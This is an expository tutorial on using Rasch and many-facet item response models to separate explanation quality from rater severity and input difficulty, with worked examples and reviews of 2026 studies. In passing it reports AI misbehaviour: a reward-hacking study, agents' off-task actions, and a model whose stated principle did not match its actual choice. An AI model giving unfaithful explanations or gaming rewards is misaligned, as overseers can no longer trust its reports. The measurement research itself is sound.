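# Separating explanation quality from rater skill and item difficulty with item response models

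## What a judgment of an explanation mixes together

Item response models are statistical models that use people's answers to estimate both their ability and the difficulty of the questions. Psychometricians, including Frederic Lord in the United States and Georg Rasch in Denmark, developed them in the 1950s and 1960s for educational and psychological tests. If two students each get 30 questions right but one took a harder test, they have not done equally well, and the models correct for the difference in difficulty.

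Researchers who study AI systems ask people, and increasingly language models, to judge explanations of what a system did, or to reach a verdict with the help of an explanation. Each judgment depends on the explanation, the judge and the difficulty of the case.

Suppose a team compares two ways of explaining an image classifier, a program that names what a photograph shows. Explanation A is a heat map over the pixels, and explanation B is a sentence. Raters score both from 1 to 5. The numbers here are invented.

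| Who rated, and on what | A: ratings | A: average | B: ratings | B: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient raters, easy photographs | 2 | 5.0 | 8 | 4.0 |
| Strict raters, hard photographs | 8 | 3.0 | 2 | 2.0 |
| All ratings | 10 | 3.4 | 10 | 3.6 |

A scores a full point higher than B in both rows, but B has the higher overall average, 3.6 to 3.4, because eight of its ten ratings came from lenient raters looking at easy photographs. With five ratings per row for each explanation, A would average 4.0 and B 3.0. Because the strict raters saw only hard photographs, we also cannot tell from these twenty ratings whether the raters' strictness or the photographs' difficulty lowered the scores in the second row.

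A *rater* is a person or language model that judges an explanation or uses one to reach a verdict. In experiments on supervising AI, the rater is usually called a "judge". An *input* is a single case, such as a photograph, a text passage or a question. A *criterion* is one line of a rating rubric, such as clarity or accuracy. An *explanation* can be a heat map, a description of what one part of a network responds to, a list of changes that would flip a decision, or an AI system's argument for its answer.

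### Three kinds of data

Some studies collect ratings on a scale. In interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had two researchers rate explanations of 40 features on a five-point scale in *From Input to Output*. A feature here is one unit of a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to break a language model's internal activity into many parts, each active on only a few texts. The two researchers' plausibility ratings had a rank correlation of 0.865. In oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check, *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) contains hand-rated critiques of philosophical and other conceptual positions. Many positions have only one critique, or only bad ones. A lone critique could get a low rating because it is weak or because the position is hard to attack.

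Other studies collect verdicts and score them against a known answer. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) showed observers a language model's explanation of one decision, asked them to predict its decision on a slightly different input, and checked the predictions by running the model. Oversight research scores judges in a similar way in debate experiments. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), judges without access to the underlying sources heard AI systems argue about COVID-19 claims and ruled on whether the claims were true. The researchers measured the percentage of correct rulings. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that human judges were right 41.3% of the time on their prior beliefs and 57.61% after a debate.

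For the remaining kind of label, nobody knows the true value. Liu and colleagues also asked their two researchers whether the texts that activate a feature and the words it promotes have the same meaning, different but linked meanings, or no coherent link. The two agreed on 70.0% of features, and there is no answer key. In oversight, *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026) reports labels from three annotators, who marked each action of an AI agent operating a computer as aligned with its task or as one of three kinds of misalignment. The majority label stood when they disagreed. A majority vote gives a careless annotator the same weight as a careful one, a problem that models for unknown true labels are designed to correct.

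Studies of labels usually report *kappa*, which measures agreement beyond chance. It is observed agreement minus chance agreement, divided by one minus chance agreement. Liu and colleagues' 70.0% agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.576, which implies chance agreement of about 29%.

### Odds, logits and the logistic curve

Percentages are an awkward unit for adding effects together. If a good explanation added 20 points to everyone's chance of a correct verdict, a rater who started at 90% would end at 110%. Item response models therefore work with odds. For a probability p, the odds are p/(1 − p), so 50% is odds of 1 and 75% is odds of 3. The *logit* is the natural logarithm of the odds:

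logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

A probability of 50% has a logit of 0, 75% has a logit of about 1.1, and 25% has a logit of about −1.1. To go back from a logit x to a probability, one uses the *logistic curve*:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The curve is S-shaped and stays between 0 and 1. A logit of 1 gives 73%, a logit of 2 gives 88% and a logit of 3 gives 95%. Each added logit multiplies the odds by about 2.72, but its effect in percentage points depends on the starting logit. Going from 0 to 1 adds 23 points, while going from 2 to 3 adds only 7.

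In the debate experiment just described, the judges went from −0.35 to 0.31 logits, a gain of about 0.66. A judge who started at 90% and gained the same amount would reach about 95%. Additive models sum explanation quality, rater severity and input difficulty on the logit scale, so they assume that strong and weak judges gain equally in logits. This assumption has to be tested with data.

### What averages and agreement leave out

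Most published evaluations of explanations average the ratings or report how often raters agree, without fitting an item response model. Two studies from 2026 are typical.

In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) tested whether automatic quality metrics match people's judgments. A counterfactual explanation lists changes to an input that would flip a classifier's decision, for instance which properties of a mushroom would have to change for the classifier to label it edible. The researchers sorted 85 explanations from three datasets (mushrooms, obesity and heart disease) into 20 overlapping batches of 12. Each of 167 participants rated one batch, answering five questions per explanation on a four-point scale where 1 is best. This produced 2,004 complete sets of ratings, an average of 23.58 per explanation.

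Individual raters agreed poorly with each other. The averages were more reliable, as expected, though Liedeker and colleagues still call their reliability modest. If only 10% of the variation in single ratings came from the explanations and the rest were independent noise, the average of 24 ratings would have a reliability of about 0.73, meaning that 73% of its variation reflected the explanations. But the rest is not all independent noise, because each participant saw only 12 of the 85 explanations. Part of the difference between two explanations' averages may therefore come from their having different groups of raters.

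The averages also depend on the inputs being explained. Heart-disease explanations got the worst mean score, 2.19, against 2.06 for mushrooms, although the same method generated all of them. The method may have done worse on clinical data, or lay participants may have found blood pressure and chest pain harder to reason about than the smell of a mushroom. One of the five questions asked whether the classifier's prediction was accurate, which depends more on the classifier and the case than on the explanation. All five answers were combined into one score because they rose and fell together, but they would also do so if some participants were more generous than others on every question.

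The study's main finding was that the metrics barely correlate with human opinion. Only one of the seven correlated significantly with the combined score across all the explanations, at 0.307. But noise in the averaged ratings weakens any correlation. If the averages had a reliability of 0.5 (an illustrative figure), a true correlation of 0.43 would appear as about 0.31, so some of the mismatch may come from the ratings rather than the metrics.

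*C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead used human raters to check a model judge. The paper introduced a new way of training sparse autoencoders and tested whether the resulting units were still easy to interpret. One language model wrote a short description of each unit from 15 texts that activated it, and another, GPT-5-mini, used the description to predict which of 15 new texts would activate it. A unit's score rose with the number of correct predictions. Three annotators then repeated the procedure on 30 units, making 450 predictions each. On average, their predictions matched GPT-5-mini's 97.3% of the time, and their scores for the units correlated with the model's at 0.74 (0.74, 0.63 and 0.86 for the individual annotators).

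A match rate of 97.3% is compatible with a correlation of 0.74 because a few mismatches can change the ranking of units. An annotator who differs on 2.7% of 450 predictions differs on about 12. With 15 predictions per unit, one changed prediction can move a unit's score by nearly 7 points, so a dozen changes can reorder the units when their scores are close together near the top of the scale. The check also cannot show what caused the mismatches. Each annotator wrote their own description of a unit before predicting, so a mismatch could mean a poor description, a careless prediction or a unit that is hard to describe. The cause matters because the method that Jin and colleagues proposed and the standard one they built it on differed by only 0.3 points in average score. That gap could disappear or grow if the judge's errors affected one method more than the other.

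High agreement can also hide differences in severity. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 language models grade student essays. Their correlations with human scores were similar, all between 0.47 and 0.56, but on a Brazilian exam scored from 0 to 1,000, the harshest and most lenient models differed by an average of 219 points on the same essays. Correlation does not measure this difference, because taking 200 points off every essay leaves it unchanged. Sunkavalli also found that asking the same model several times and averaging its scores made them steadier but no more accurate.

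Low agreement is just as ambiguous. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026), two people checked model judges on 120 items and agreed with each other on 93% of them, a kappa of 0.85. Their kappa fell to 0.33 and 0.44 in two categories, and the model judges also did worst in those categories. This suggests that the items were hard, but each category had only 15 of them, so one or two answers could change kappa substantially. The cause is less clear in *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), where pairs of annotators checked an automatic scorer's findings on 53 transcripts of conversations between AI agents. The annotators agreed with each other on 76% of findings, less often than either agreed with the scorer. Their kappa was only 0.14 because nearly everyone answered "correct" nearly every time, so chance alone would have produced about 72% agreement. The paper acknowledges that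 its figures "mix scorer and annotator error".

### Liked, helpful and faithful

An explanation can please people, help them reach correct verdicts, or accurately describe what the AI system did. These are separate properties, and a model fitted to data on one of them estimates only that one, even if it corrects for rater severity and item difficulty.

Questionnaires measure explanation quality. *XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality* (Wijekoon, Wiratunga and colleagues, 2024) draws on the eight-statement Hoffman Satisfaction Scale and the ten-statement System Causability Scale for a set of 18 statements about a whole exchange with a system that explains itself. The statements concern learning, usefulness for the task, fulfilment and engagement, and respondents mark their agreement from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 90. In a trial with 238 participants, a well-designed exchange averaged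 70.96 and a deliberately poor one 57.97. The 18 answers were also highly consistent with one another (Cronbach's alpha was 0.956, out of a maximum of 1). But when a classifier used all of a participant's answers to predict which version that person had seen, it was right only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Each participant saw one version, so a generous person who saw the poor exchange and a harsh person who saw the good one can end up with the same total.

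Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, measured both liking and help. High-school graduates judged whether an AI system's answers to science and mathematics problems were right. The problems were mostly too hard for them, and half of the answers were right. Each group saw either the answer alone, or the answer with the system's reasoning trace (the text it generated on the way to the answer), a summary of that trace, an argument for the answer, or arguments on both sides. Participants also said whether the explanation helped them understand how the system reached its answer, which is closer to liking than to help in the sense used here.

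| What participants saw | Called it helpful | Correct verdicts | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | not asked | 53.8% | 54.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 83.0% | 58.3% | 58.0% |
| Arguments on both sides | 72.4% | 60.4% | 46.9% |
| Summary of reasoning | 64.0% | 56.2% | 51.0% |
| Full reasoning trace | 56.5% | 60.4% | 54.0% |

The one-sided argument was the most popular explanation, and it led people to accept more wrong answers than any other. The least popular, the full trace, tied for the most correct verdicts. With 25 participants per group and eight problems each, chance alone moves an accuracy figure by three or four points, so it could explain the gap between 58.3% and 60.4%. Popularity varied by 26 points, yet people's verdicts were not visibly more accurate with the more popular explanations. To help control for difficulty, Palod and colleagues gave everyone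 the same four problems and drew the other four at random. The accuracies in the table pool both sets.

The explanations people like are sometimes also the ones that help them. In *Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty* (2026), explanations that a computational model ranked higher got better helpfulness ratings. In separate experiments, people who received those explanations found shorter routes through a partly hidden map.

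Faithfulness is harder to define. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) shows that accepted definitions can rank the same two explanations in opposite order. For example, this can happen when one test removes the parts of an input that an explanation highlights and measures how much the output changes, while another keeps only those parts and measures how much of the output is preserved.

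Mayne and colleagues define a faithful explanation as one that helps an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs, so each prediction can be checked against the model's actual behavior. Five language models served as observers and made each prediction with and without the explanation. The score is the gain in accuracy divided by the largest gain possible. If observers were right 80% of the time without explanations and 86% with them, the score would be 6/20, or 30%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of inputs, the scores ranged from 11% to 37%.

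All five observers predicted wrongly for 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and steering it into four women. It chose not to act and cited a principle of not taking active measures, but when the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve. All five observers made the same wrong prediction, and this shared bias was detectable only because the model's actual choice was known. The faithfulness score also depends on the raters and inputs, since the same explanation can get a different gain with weaker observers or easier changed inputs.

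## Adding quality, severity and difficulty on one scale

Georg Rasch published the simplest of these models in 1960, for tests with right and wrong answers. In the Rasch model each person has an ability, each question has a difficulty, and the logit of a correct answer is the difference between the two. For a rater who gives verdicts on inputs, that means:

logit(P(correct)) = rater skill − input difficulty

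A rater whose skill equals the input's difficulty is right half the time. If the rater also has an explanation to work with, its quality is a third term:

logit(P(correct)) = rater skill + explanation quality − input difficulty

On an input of difficulty 1.5, a rater with a skill of 0.5 starts at −1 logits, or a probability of 27%. An explanation of quality 1 raises this to 0 logits, or 50%.

The curve falls toward 0% as inputs get harder, but someone who guesses on a question with two possible answers is still right half the time. Some models therefore add a floor. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, suggests a floor of about 25% for questions with four options.

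### From verdicts to ratings

A rating from 1 to 5 has more than two outcomes, so one logit is not enough. The many-facet Rasch model, which John Linacre introduced in 1989, compares each category with the one just below it. If P_k is the probability of a rating of k, then:

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = explanation quality − rater severity − criterion difficulty − threshold_k

A *facet* is one of the sources of variation in the model, here the explanations, the raters and the criteria. *Explanation quality* is one number per explanation, the same for everybody who rates it. *Rater severity* is one number per rater. If one rater is one logit more severe than another, their odds of giving any score rather than the one below it, such as a 5 rather than a 4, are 2.72 times lower. *Criterion difficulty* is high for criteria on which raters rarely give good scores.

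A *threshold* is the point at which two neighboring categories are equally likely. A five-point scale has four thresholds, one for each step. They are needed because the steps are rarely the same size. If raters go from 3 to 4 easily but give a 5 only to something exceptional, the last threshold is far above the one before it. Thresholds can also come out in the wrong order, a sign that raters are not using the categories as intended.

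An input term would go in the same place as the others:

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = explanation quality − rater severity − input difficulty − criterion difficulty − threshold_k

This works if several explanation methods each explain the same inputs, and "explanation quality" then means the quality of the method. If each explanation has its own input, we can estimate only the difference between quality and input difficulty from the ratings. The heart-disease and mushroom explanations that Liedeker and colleagues collected are like this, since each one concerns a single case.

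The scale has no natural zero, because adding 1 to every explanation's quality and every rater's severity leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Analysts therefore have to choose an origin, usually by setting the average severity, the average criterion difficulty and the sum of the thresholds to zero. They leave quality unconstrained, and a quality of 0 then means that a rater of average severity, on a criterion of average difficulty, is as likely to give the top category as the bottom one. The choice of origin is harmless within one set of ratings but complicates comparisons between sets fitted separately.

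### A worked example

Here is a small invented case on a three-point scale, with thresholds at −1 and +1. Call the sum of the other terms (quality minus severity minus criterion difficulty) the net value. When it is 0, the log odds of a 2 over a 1 are 0 − (−1) = 1, so a 2 is 2.72 times as likely as a 1. The log odds of a 3 over a 2 are −1, so a 3 is 2.72 times less likely than a 2. The probabilities have to add up to one, which makes them 21%, 58% and 21%. The same steps for two other net values give this table:

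| Net value | Chance of a 1 | Chance of a 2 | Chance of a 3 | Expected rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 47% | 47% | 6% | 1.6 |
| 0 | 21% | 58% | 21% | 2.0 |
| +1 | 6% | 47% | 47% | 2.4 |

A harsh rater scores explanation A on ten equally difficult criteria, and a lenient rater scores explanation B on the same ten. Both also score a third explanation, C.

| Explanation | Harsh rater's average | Lenient rater's average | Raw mean |
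|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | – | 2.0 |
| B | – | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| C | 1.6 | 2.4 | 2.0 |

A should rank above B even though B has the higher raw mean, because the harsh rater scored A above C, while the lenient rater scored B and C equally.

In the model, C's averages of 1.6 and 2.4 correspond to net values of −1 and +1, as the first table shows. C's quality is the same for both raters, so the difference of 2 logits must come from the raters. If their severities average zero, the harsh rater is at +1, the lenient rater is at −1 and C's quality is 0. A has a net value of 0 with the harsh rater, so its quality is 1. B has a net value of +1 with the lenient rater, so its quality is 0. To convert these qualities back to the rating scale, one calculates what a rater of average severity would have given, which psychometricians call a *fair average*. It is 2.4 for A and 2.0 for B, the reverse of their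 raw means.

All of this depends on the raters sharing explanation C, because without a shared explanation, nobody could tell a harsh rater from one who happened to get a bad explanation. Twenty scores per rater are also too few for a precise estimate.

Reversals like this happen in real data. In the Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009), Thomas Eckes analyzed essays by 307 people taking a test of German as a foreign language. Eighteen trained specialists rated the essays on three criteria, usually with two raters per essay, on a scale coded from 2 to 5. The raters' severities spanned 4.64 logits, nearly a third of the range of the writers' abilities. The most severe rater would have scored the same work 1.23 points lower than the most lenient, a difference of more than a whole level.

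| Essay writer | Severities of the two raters | Observed average | Fair average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | 2.09 and 2.40 | 4.33 | 4.84 |
| 059 | −1.00 and −2.01 | 4.50 | 4.12 |
| 213 | 2.09 and −2.01 | 3.83 | 3.88 |

The adjustment reverses the order of writer 111, who had the two harshest raters, and writer 059, who had two of the most lenient. For writer 213, the effects of a harsh and a lenient rater canceled out. Over the whole test, observed and fair averages correlated at 0.96, but 53 people (17.3%) would have received a different final level, 41 of them a lower one.

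The new levels are better only if a single number can describe each rater's severity. Eckes points out that the harshest rater was harsh mainly on weaker essays. This rater gave writer 111, a strong one, two top scores out of three. The model still applies the rater's overall severity, so 4.84 may be too generous for this writer. The Council of Europe chapter also reports that raters' severity often varied by criterion. In 10 of the 54 combinations of rater and criterion, scores differed from the model's predictions by at least two standard errors.

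Fair averages are still in use. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026), a study of language models that grade second-language writing, uses fair averages computed from 12 selected raters as the reference scores for essays.

### Why equal slopes matter

In the Rasch family, quality has the same effect on every rater's log odds of accepting an explanation. If we plot each rater's log odds against quality, we get parallel lines. Severity only shifts a rater's line sideways.

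Parallel lines make total scores *sufficient*, meaning that once we know an explanation's total, the individual ratings contain no further information about its quality. To see why, let the harsh and lenient raters from the example, with severities of +1 and −1, simply accept or reject each explanation. Suppose exactly one of them accepts. The odds that it was the lenient one are:

e^(quality + 1) / e^(quality − 1) = e² ≈ 7.4

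When exactly one of the two raters accepts an explanation, it is the lenient rater in 88% of cases, whatever the explanation's quality, because quality cancels out. Knowing which rater accepted therefore adds no information about quality beyond the fact that one of them did. The same argument applies to ratings on a scale, where the sum of the ratings is a sufficient statistic for quality.

A raw total is sufficient for estimating quality only within a given set of raters and criteria. A total of 20 from harsh raters indicates a better explanation than a total of 20 from lenient ones. The model puts totals from different sets on a common scale so they can be compared.

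Rater severity cancels in the same way when we compare two explanations, A and B. Among raters who accept exactly one of them, the odds of accepting A are e^(quality of A − quality of B), whatever the rater's severity, so we don't need to estimate severity at all. If 30 of 40 such raters accept A, the odds are 3 to 1, and A's quality is higher by ln 3, or about 1.1 logits. A much harsher group would reject both explanations more often, leaving fewer useful cases, but should give the same difference. Rasch called this property *specific objectivity*. The Bradley-Terry model, which ranks chatbots from people's choices between two responses, has the same mathematical form as Rasch's model, with a second competitor in place of the question.

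These benefits are specific to the logistic curve. Stanford AIMS Lab works through a proof for models in which the chance of success is a smooth rising function of a difference, such as skill minus difficulty. In these models, the total score can be a sufficient statistic only if the function is logistic. Most evaluations that report a plain average assume a logistic curve without testing it.

These benefits are lost if raters' slopes differ. Suppose one rater is discerning, with a slope of 2, and another barely notices quality, with a slope of 0.5. A true gap of 1 logit between two explanations becomes 2 logits in the first rater's verdicts and half a logit in the second's. Both raters still favor the better explanation, but the size of the gap depends on which rater the researchers recruited. Which rater is harsher also depends on the explanation's quality. If both are equally likely to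 accept or reject an explanation of quality 0, the discerning rater accepts an explanation of quality 1 more often (88% against 62%) and one of quality −1 less often (12% against 38%). The total number of acceptances is no longer a sufficient statistic, because an acceptance from the discerning rater is better evidence of quality. The sufficient statistic is instead a total that weights each acceptance by the rater's slope.

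Researchers disagree about what to do when the model fits badly. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, follow the Rasch tradition, which treats a bad fit as information about the raters or the rubric, not as a reason to change the model. Others let the slopes vary and give up rater-free comparison, as *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) does. It criticizes the usual many-facet models for assuming that all raters are equally consistent and that a rater's severity is the same for everyone they assess and unaffected by the order in which they work.

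Additivity is easier to check with language models as raters than with people. A person who rates the same explanation fifty times will remember the earlier answers, but a model with no memory between queries can answer fifty times independently. Suppose one model accepts A 80% of the time and B 50% of the time, a gap of 1.39 logits. If another model accepts A 50% of the time and B 20% of the time, its gap is the same, and the two models are consistent with parallel lines. If the second model instead accepts B 40% of the time, its gap is only 0.41 logits, and the lines are not parallel. The check requires some randomness in the answers, because a model set to always choose its most likely answer will accept at a rate of 0% or 100%, and neither has a finite logit.

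### Raters who stay in the middle

A rater can be neither harsh nor lenient and still distort the results by avoiding the ends of the scale. Psychometricians call this habit *centrality*. The model can represent it if each rater gets their own thresholds:

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = explanation quality − rater severity − criterion difficulty − threshold_k for this rater

Severity shifts all of a rater's thresholds in the same direction, while centrality spreads them apart. On the three-point scale, a rater with thresholds at −1 and +1 and a rater with thresholds at −3 and +3 both have a severity of zero, and both average 2.0 on an explanation of quality 0. But the first gives that explanation a 2 in 58% of cases, and the second in 91%. For an excellent explanation (quality 2), the first rater averages 2.7 and the second 2.3. For a poor one (quality −2), they average 1.3 and 1.7.

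If the model has only one set of thresholds for everyone, it has to treat the second rater's habit as severity. This rater will then look harsh by about 1.4 logits if they see only excellent explanations, and equally lenient if they see only poor ones. Separate thresholds for each rater prevent this, and the total score remains sufficient because quality still has the same multiplier for everyone.

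A common index of centrality is the standard deviation of a rater's thresholds, which is large for raters who favor the middle of the scale. Eckes and Jin (2021) compared this index with estimates from a model that has an explicit centrality parameter and found that the two correlated much as they had predicted. Infit, a more general measure of inconsistency, is a poor substitute. Jin and Eckes (2022) found that it could lead to wrong conclusions about centrality when criteria differed widely in difficulty.

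Separate thresholds require much more data. Linacre's rule of thumb, which the Council of Europe chapter repeats, is at least 30 ratings for each rater or other element and 10 for each category. With shared thresholds, the 10 ratings per category can come from all the raters combined, but with separate thresholds each rater has to use every category about ten times, which is hard on a seven-point scale when most of the material is good.

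### Fifteen raters and nineteen summarizers

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, applied this model to AI-generated text. They used ratings of news summaries, which OpenAI had collected when comparing several ways of training language models to summarize. Fifteen trained raters scored summaries from 1 to 7 on content coverage, factual accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The data contain 6,312 ratings across 639 articles, and each rating consists of one rater's scores for one summary. The summaries came from 19 sources, which the paper calls policies: 17 versions of language models, human writers, and a baseline that copies an article's first three sentences.

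These are summaries, not explanations of what an AI system did, but the structure is much the same. The article is the input, the summarizer corresponds to the method that generates explanations, and the four criteria could be used for explanations with little change. The arithmetic and the design problems therefore apply to explanations too, though the differences between raters may be larger or smaller. Accuracy also means something different for explanations. Raters can check a summary against the article, but they usually cannot see what happened inside an AI system, so they rate how accurate an explanation sounds.

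Only 371 summaries had two or more raters, and agreement on those was poor to moderate. The study measured agreement with a version of kappa that penalizes disagreements by the square of their size, so a 7 against a 4 counts nine times as much as a 7 against a 6. Kappa was 0.50 for factual accuracy, 0.48 for coverage, 0.47 for overall quality and 0.31 for coherence. On factual accuracy, raters gave identical scores 68.5% of the time and scores within a point 77.4% of the time. Kappa was still only 0.50 because most raters gave many 7s, so they would often have agreed by chance.

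Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish then fitted a many-facet model with separate thresholds for each rater. Most raters had severities near zero, but three (2, 6 and 8) were consistently lenient and three (4, 10 and 12) were mostly severe. Rater 10 stood out for high severity and for widely spread thresholds on many of the systems. In one passage, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish describe raters who avoid the extremes as having thresholds closer together, but their index treats a wide spread as centrality. The index is correct on this point, as the three-point example shows.

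To see whether the correction mattered, they ranked the 19 systems in three ways: by raw mean rating, with a Rasch-type model that had no rater term, and with the many-facet model.

- On raw means, the best language model was T5, with 11 billion parameters. Next came a model of 6.7 billion parameters that had learned from human-written summaries of the same kind of news article, and then one of the same size that OpenAI had trained with human feedback.
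- In the model with no rater term, the human-feedback model moved up to second, just behind T5.
- In the many-facet model, two human-feedback models came first, ahead of the human-written summaries and every other system. One of them has only 1.3 billion parameters. T5 and the model trained on news summaries followed.

Models with no training in summarization stayed near the bottom throughout. According to Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, some systems had looked good only because their raters were lenient, and others had looked bad because their raters were unusually harsh or stuck to the middle of the scale. The leading human-feedback model, for example, had several severe raters, including Rater 10.

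However, the correction for rater severity does not explain all of the change. The larger human-feedback model had already moved above its rival in the second ranking, which makes no such correction. The statistical model behind that ranking used scores averaged across raters and rounded to whole numbers, and it allowed the steps of the scale to differ by criterion. Any of these choices could have moved a system up or down by a place.

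### Can separate fits compare systems?

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish first tried to estimate all 19 systems in one model, with the system as a facet. They could not because of "identification issues", so they fitted a separate model for each system. They do not go into detail, but a likely reason is that every summary belongs to exactly one system. If we add 1 to a system's quality and subtract 1 from the quality of each of its summaries, every predicted rating stays the same, so both versions fit any data equally well.

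Fitting each system separately avoids this problem but creates a more serious one, because each fit has its own zero. Suppose two systems both have a quality of 1, but the first happened to get raters with an average severity of 0.5 and the second got raters with an average of −0.5. If each fit sets its own raters' average severity to zero, the estimated qualities are 0.5 and 1.5, because each estimate includes the effect of its raters' average severity. Separate fits can correct for differences between raters of the same system, but the new ranking is also supposed to correct for one system having harsher raters than another, which separate fits can't do.

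Separate fits would work if all 15 raters scored every system and each rater was equally harsh on all of them, because zero would then mean the same thing in every fit. The adjustment would also be useful, since a raw mean gives more weight to raters who gave more ratings, while the model would weight all 15 equally. The study gives reasons to doubt both conditions. In its plot of average rater profiles, the size of each point shows how many systems that rater scored, which suggests that not everyone scored all of them. The raters' estimated severities also varied from system to system, which could mean that they were harsher on some systems or only that zero had moved. The paper does not state how zero was set in each fit. If average quality had been fixed at zero, every system would have averaged zero and the systems could not have been ranked.

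The articles pose a similar problem. According to the paper, most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they saw. But 6,312 ratings across 639 articles average fewer than ten each, so many articles must lack ratings for some systems. A system rated on easier articles would have an advantage, and the model has no input term to correct for this.

Each separate fit also uses little data. The 6,312 ratings average about 22 per rater for each system, or about 88 scores if each rating covers all four criteria. The model has to estimate a rater's severity and six thresholds from these scores, even though most raters seldom used the lower half of the scale. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish acknowledge that some of their estimates rest on small samples, and call the study a proof of concept. It shows that these raters differed in severity and that rankings can depend on the statistical model,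 but it does not establish that the human-feedback models wrote the best summaries.

Fitting one model to all the summaries would be a better basis for the comparison. The model needs no term for the system, because each summary gets its own quality, each rater gets one severity for the whole dataset, and the analyst averages the qualities by system afterwards. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, fitted a model of this kind to 1,600 news summaries. Sixteen systems had each summarized the same 100 articles, and eight people had rated the summaries on four criteria. The researchers were not trying to rank the systems, but their fit puts all the summaries on one scale. Differences in article difficulty would cancel out when comparing the systems' averages, because every system summarized the same articles.

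Cong and colleagues ran separate fits for people and language models, and the two sets of quality estimates had a correlation of 0.37 across the 1,600 summaries. Correlating the estimates is a safer use of separate fits because moving the zero of either scale doesn't change the correlation. Comparing average quality between the two scales would have been meaningless, since the difference depends on where each zero is set.

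When separate fits are unavoidable, their scales need a common reference point. Sachdeva and Boudol had two scales from ratings of hate speech in social media comments, one based on human raters and the other on nine language models. They note that the distance between two survey questions can be compared directly across the scales, but the difficulty of a single question cannot. They therefore shifted the human scale until a question about the comment's sentiment had the same value on both.

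They also tried a stricter method, fixing the comments' scores and the questions' difficulties at the values estimated from human ratings and estimating only the language models' severities and thresholds. The equivalent for the summaries would be to estimate each rater's severity and thresholds once from all the data, then hold them fixed while estimating each system's quality. Both methods depend on the values held fixed. If language models read the sentiment question differently from people, the whole scale shifts, and if Rater 10 was harsher on some systems than on others, fixing that rater's severity would make the quality estimates for those systems too low.

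## Letting raters and inputs differ in sensitivity

The many-facet Rasch model assumes that a better explanation raises every rater's log odds by the same amount. The *two-parameter logistic model* drops this assumption. In an ordinary test, it gives the probability of a correct answer as:

P = σ(a(θ − b))

Here σ is the logistic curve, θ is the person's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is the question's *discrimination*, or slope. One extra unit of ability raises the log odds of a correct answer by a. The Rasch model is the special case in which a is 1 for every question.

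When raters accept or reject explanations, θ represents explanation quality, and b combines rater severity with input difficulty. It is less obvious how to assign the slope, a. In test theory, each question has its own slope, but an acceptance depends on an explanation, a rater and an input, and any of these could have one.

### Whose slope?

Each rater has a slope that describes how strongly they respond to quality. A rater who is tired, misunderstands the task or mostly rewards length will accept good and bad explanations at nearly the same rate.

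An input's slope describes how well that input separates good explanations from bad ones. A heat map of random patches will land on a zebra that fills the photograph, so raters may like it as much as an accurate map, but it will mostly miss a zebra standing in one corner. When raters give verdicts, a low-slope input might be an ambiguous question, on which skilled raters with good explanations do little better than anyone else.

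Insensitive raters and uninformative inputs need different remedies, since new raters won't help if the photographs are uninformative. But if every rater sees different inputs, we cannot tell from the data whether a rater is insensitive or happened to get uninformative inputs.

A separate slope for each explanation would measure how divisive that explanation is, because a high slope widens the gap between strict and lenient raters' ratings. The order of two explanations with different slopes could then depend on how strict the rater is, which is a drawback if the aim is to rank them.

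Raters and inputs can both have slopes. Uto and Ueno's *A generalized many-facet Rasch model and its Bayesian estimation* multiplies a rater's slope by a task's slope, so a rater with a slope of 1.5 on an input with a slope of 0.5 has a combined slope of 0.75. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* uses the same product and adds a term for the position in the rating session, so sensitivity can rise as raters warm up and fall as they tire. GLAD, a model for unknown true labels, also multiplies a rater term by an input term.

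When the slopes are free, quality is no longer measured in logits. Analysts usually set its standard deviation to 1, because otherwise they could double every slope and halve everything else without changing any prediction.

### How much one verdict should count

Take two raters with a severity of 0 and slopes of 0.3 and 1.5. They accept explanations at these rates:

| Explanation quality | Rater with slope 0.3 | Rater with slope 1.5 |
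|---|---|---|
| −1 | 43% | 18% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| +1 | 57% | 82% |

Suppose an explanation is equally likely to have a quality of +1 or −1. If the sensitive rater accepts it, the odds that its quality is +1 rise from 1 to about 4.5, which is e^1.5. If the insensitive rater accepts it, they rise to only 1.35, or e^0.3. The logs of these odds are the raters' slopes, so the sensitive rater's verdict should count five times as much. If two insensitive raters accept the explanation and the sensitive one rejects it, the log odds are 0.3 + 0.3 − 1.5 = −0.9, which leaves a 29% chance that its quality is +1, even though a majority vote would accept it.

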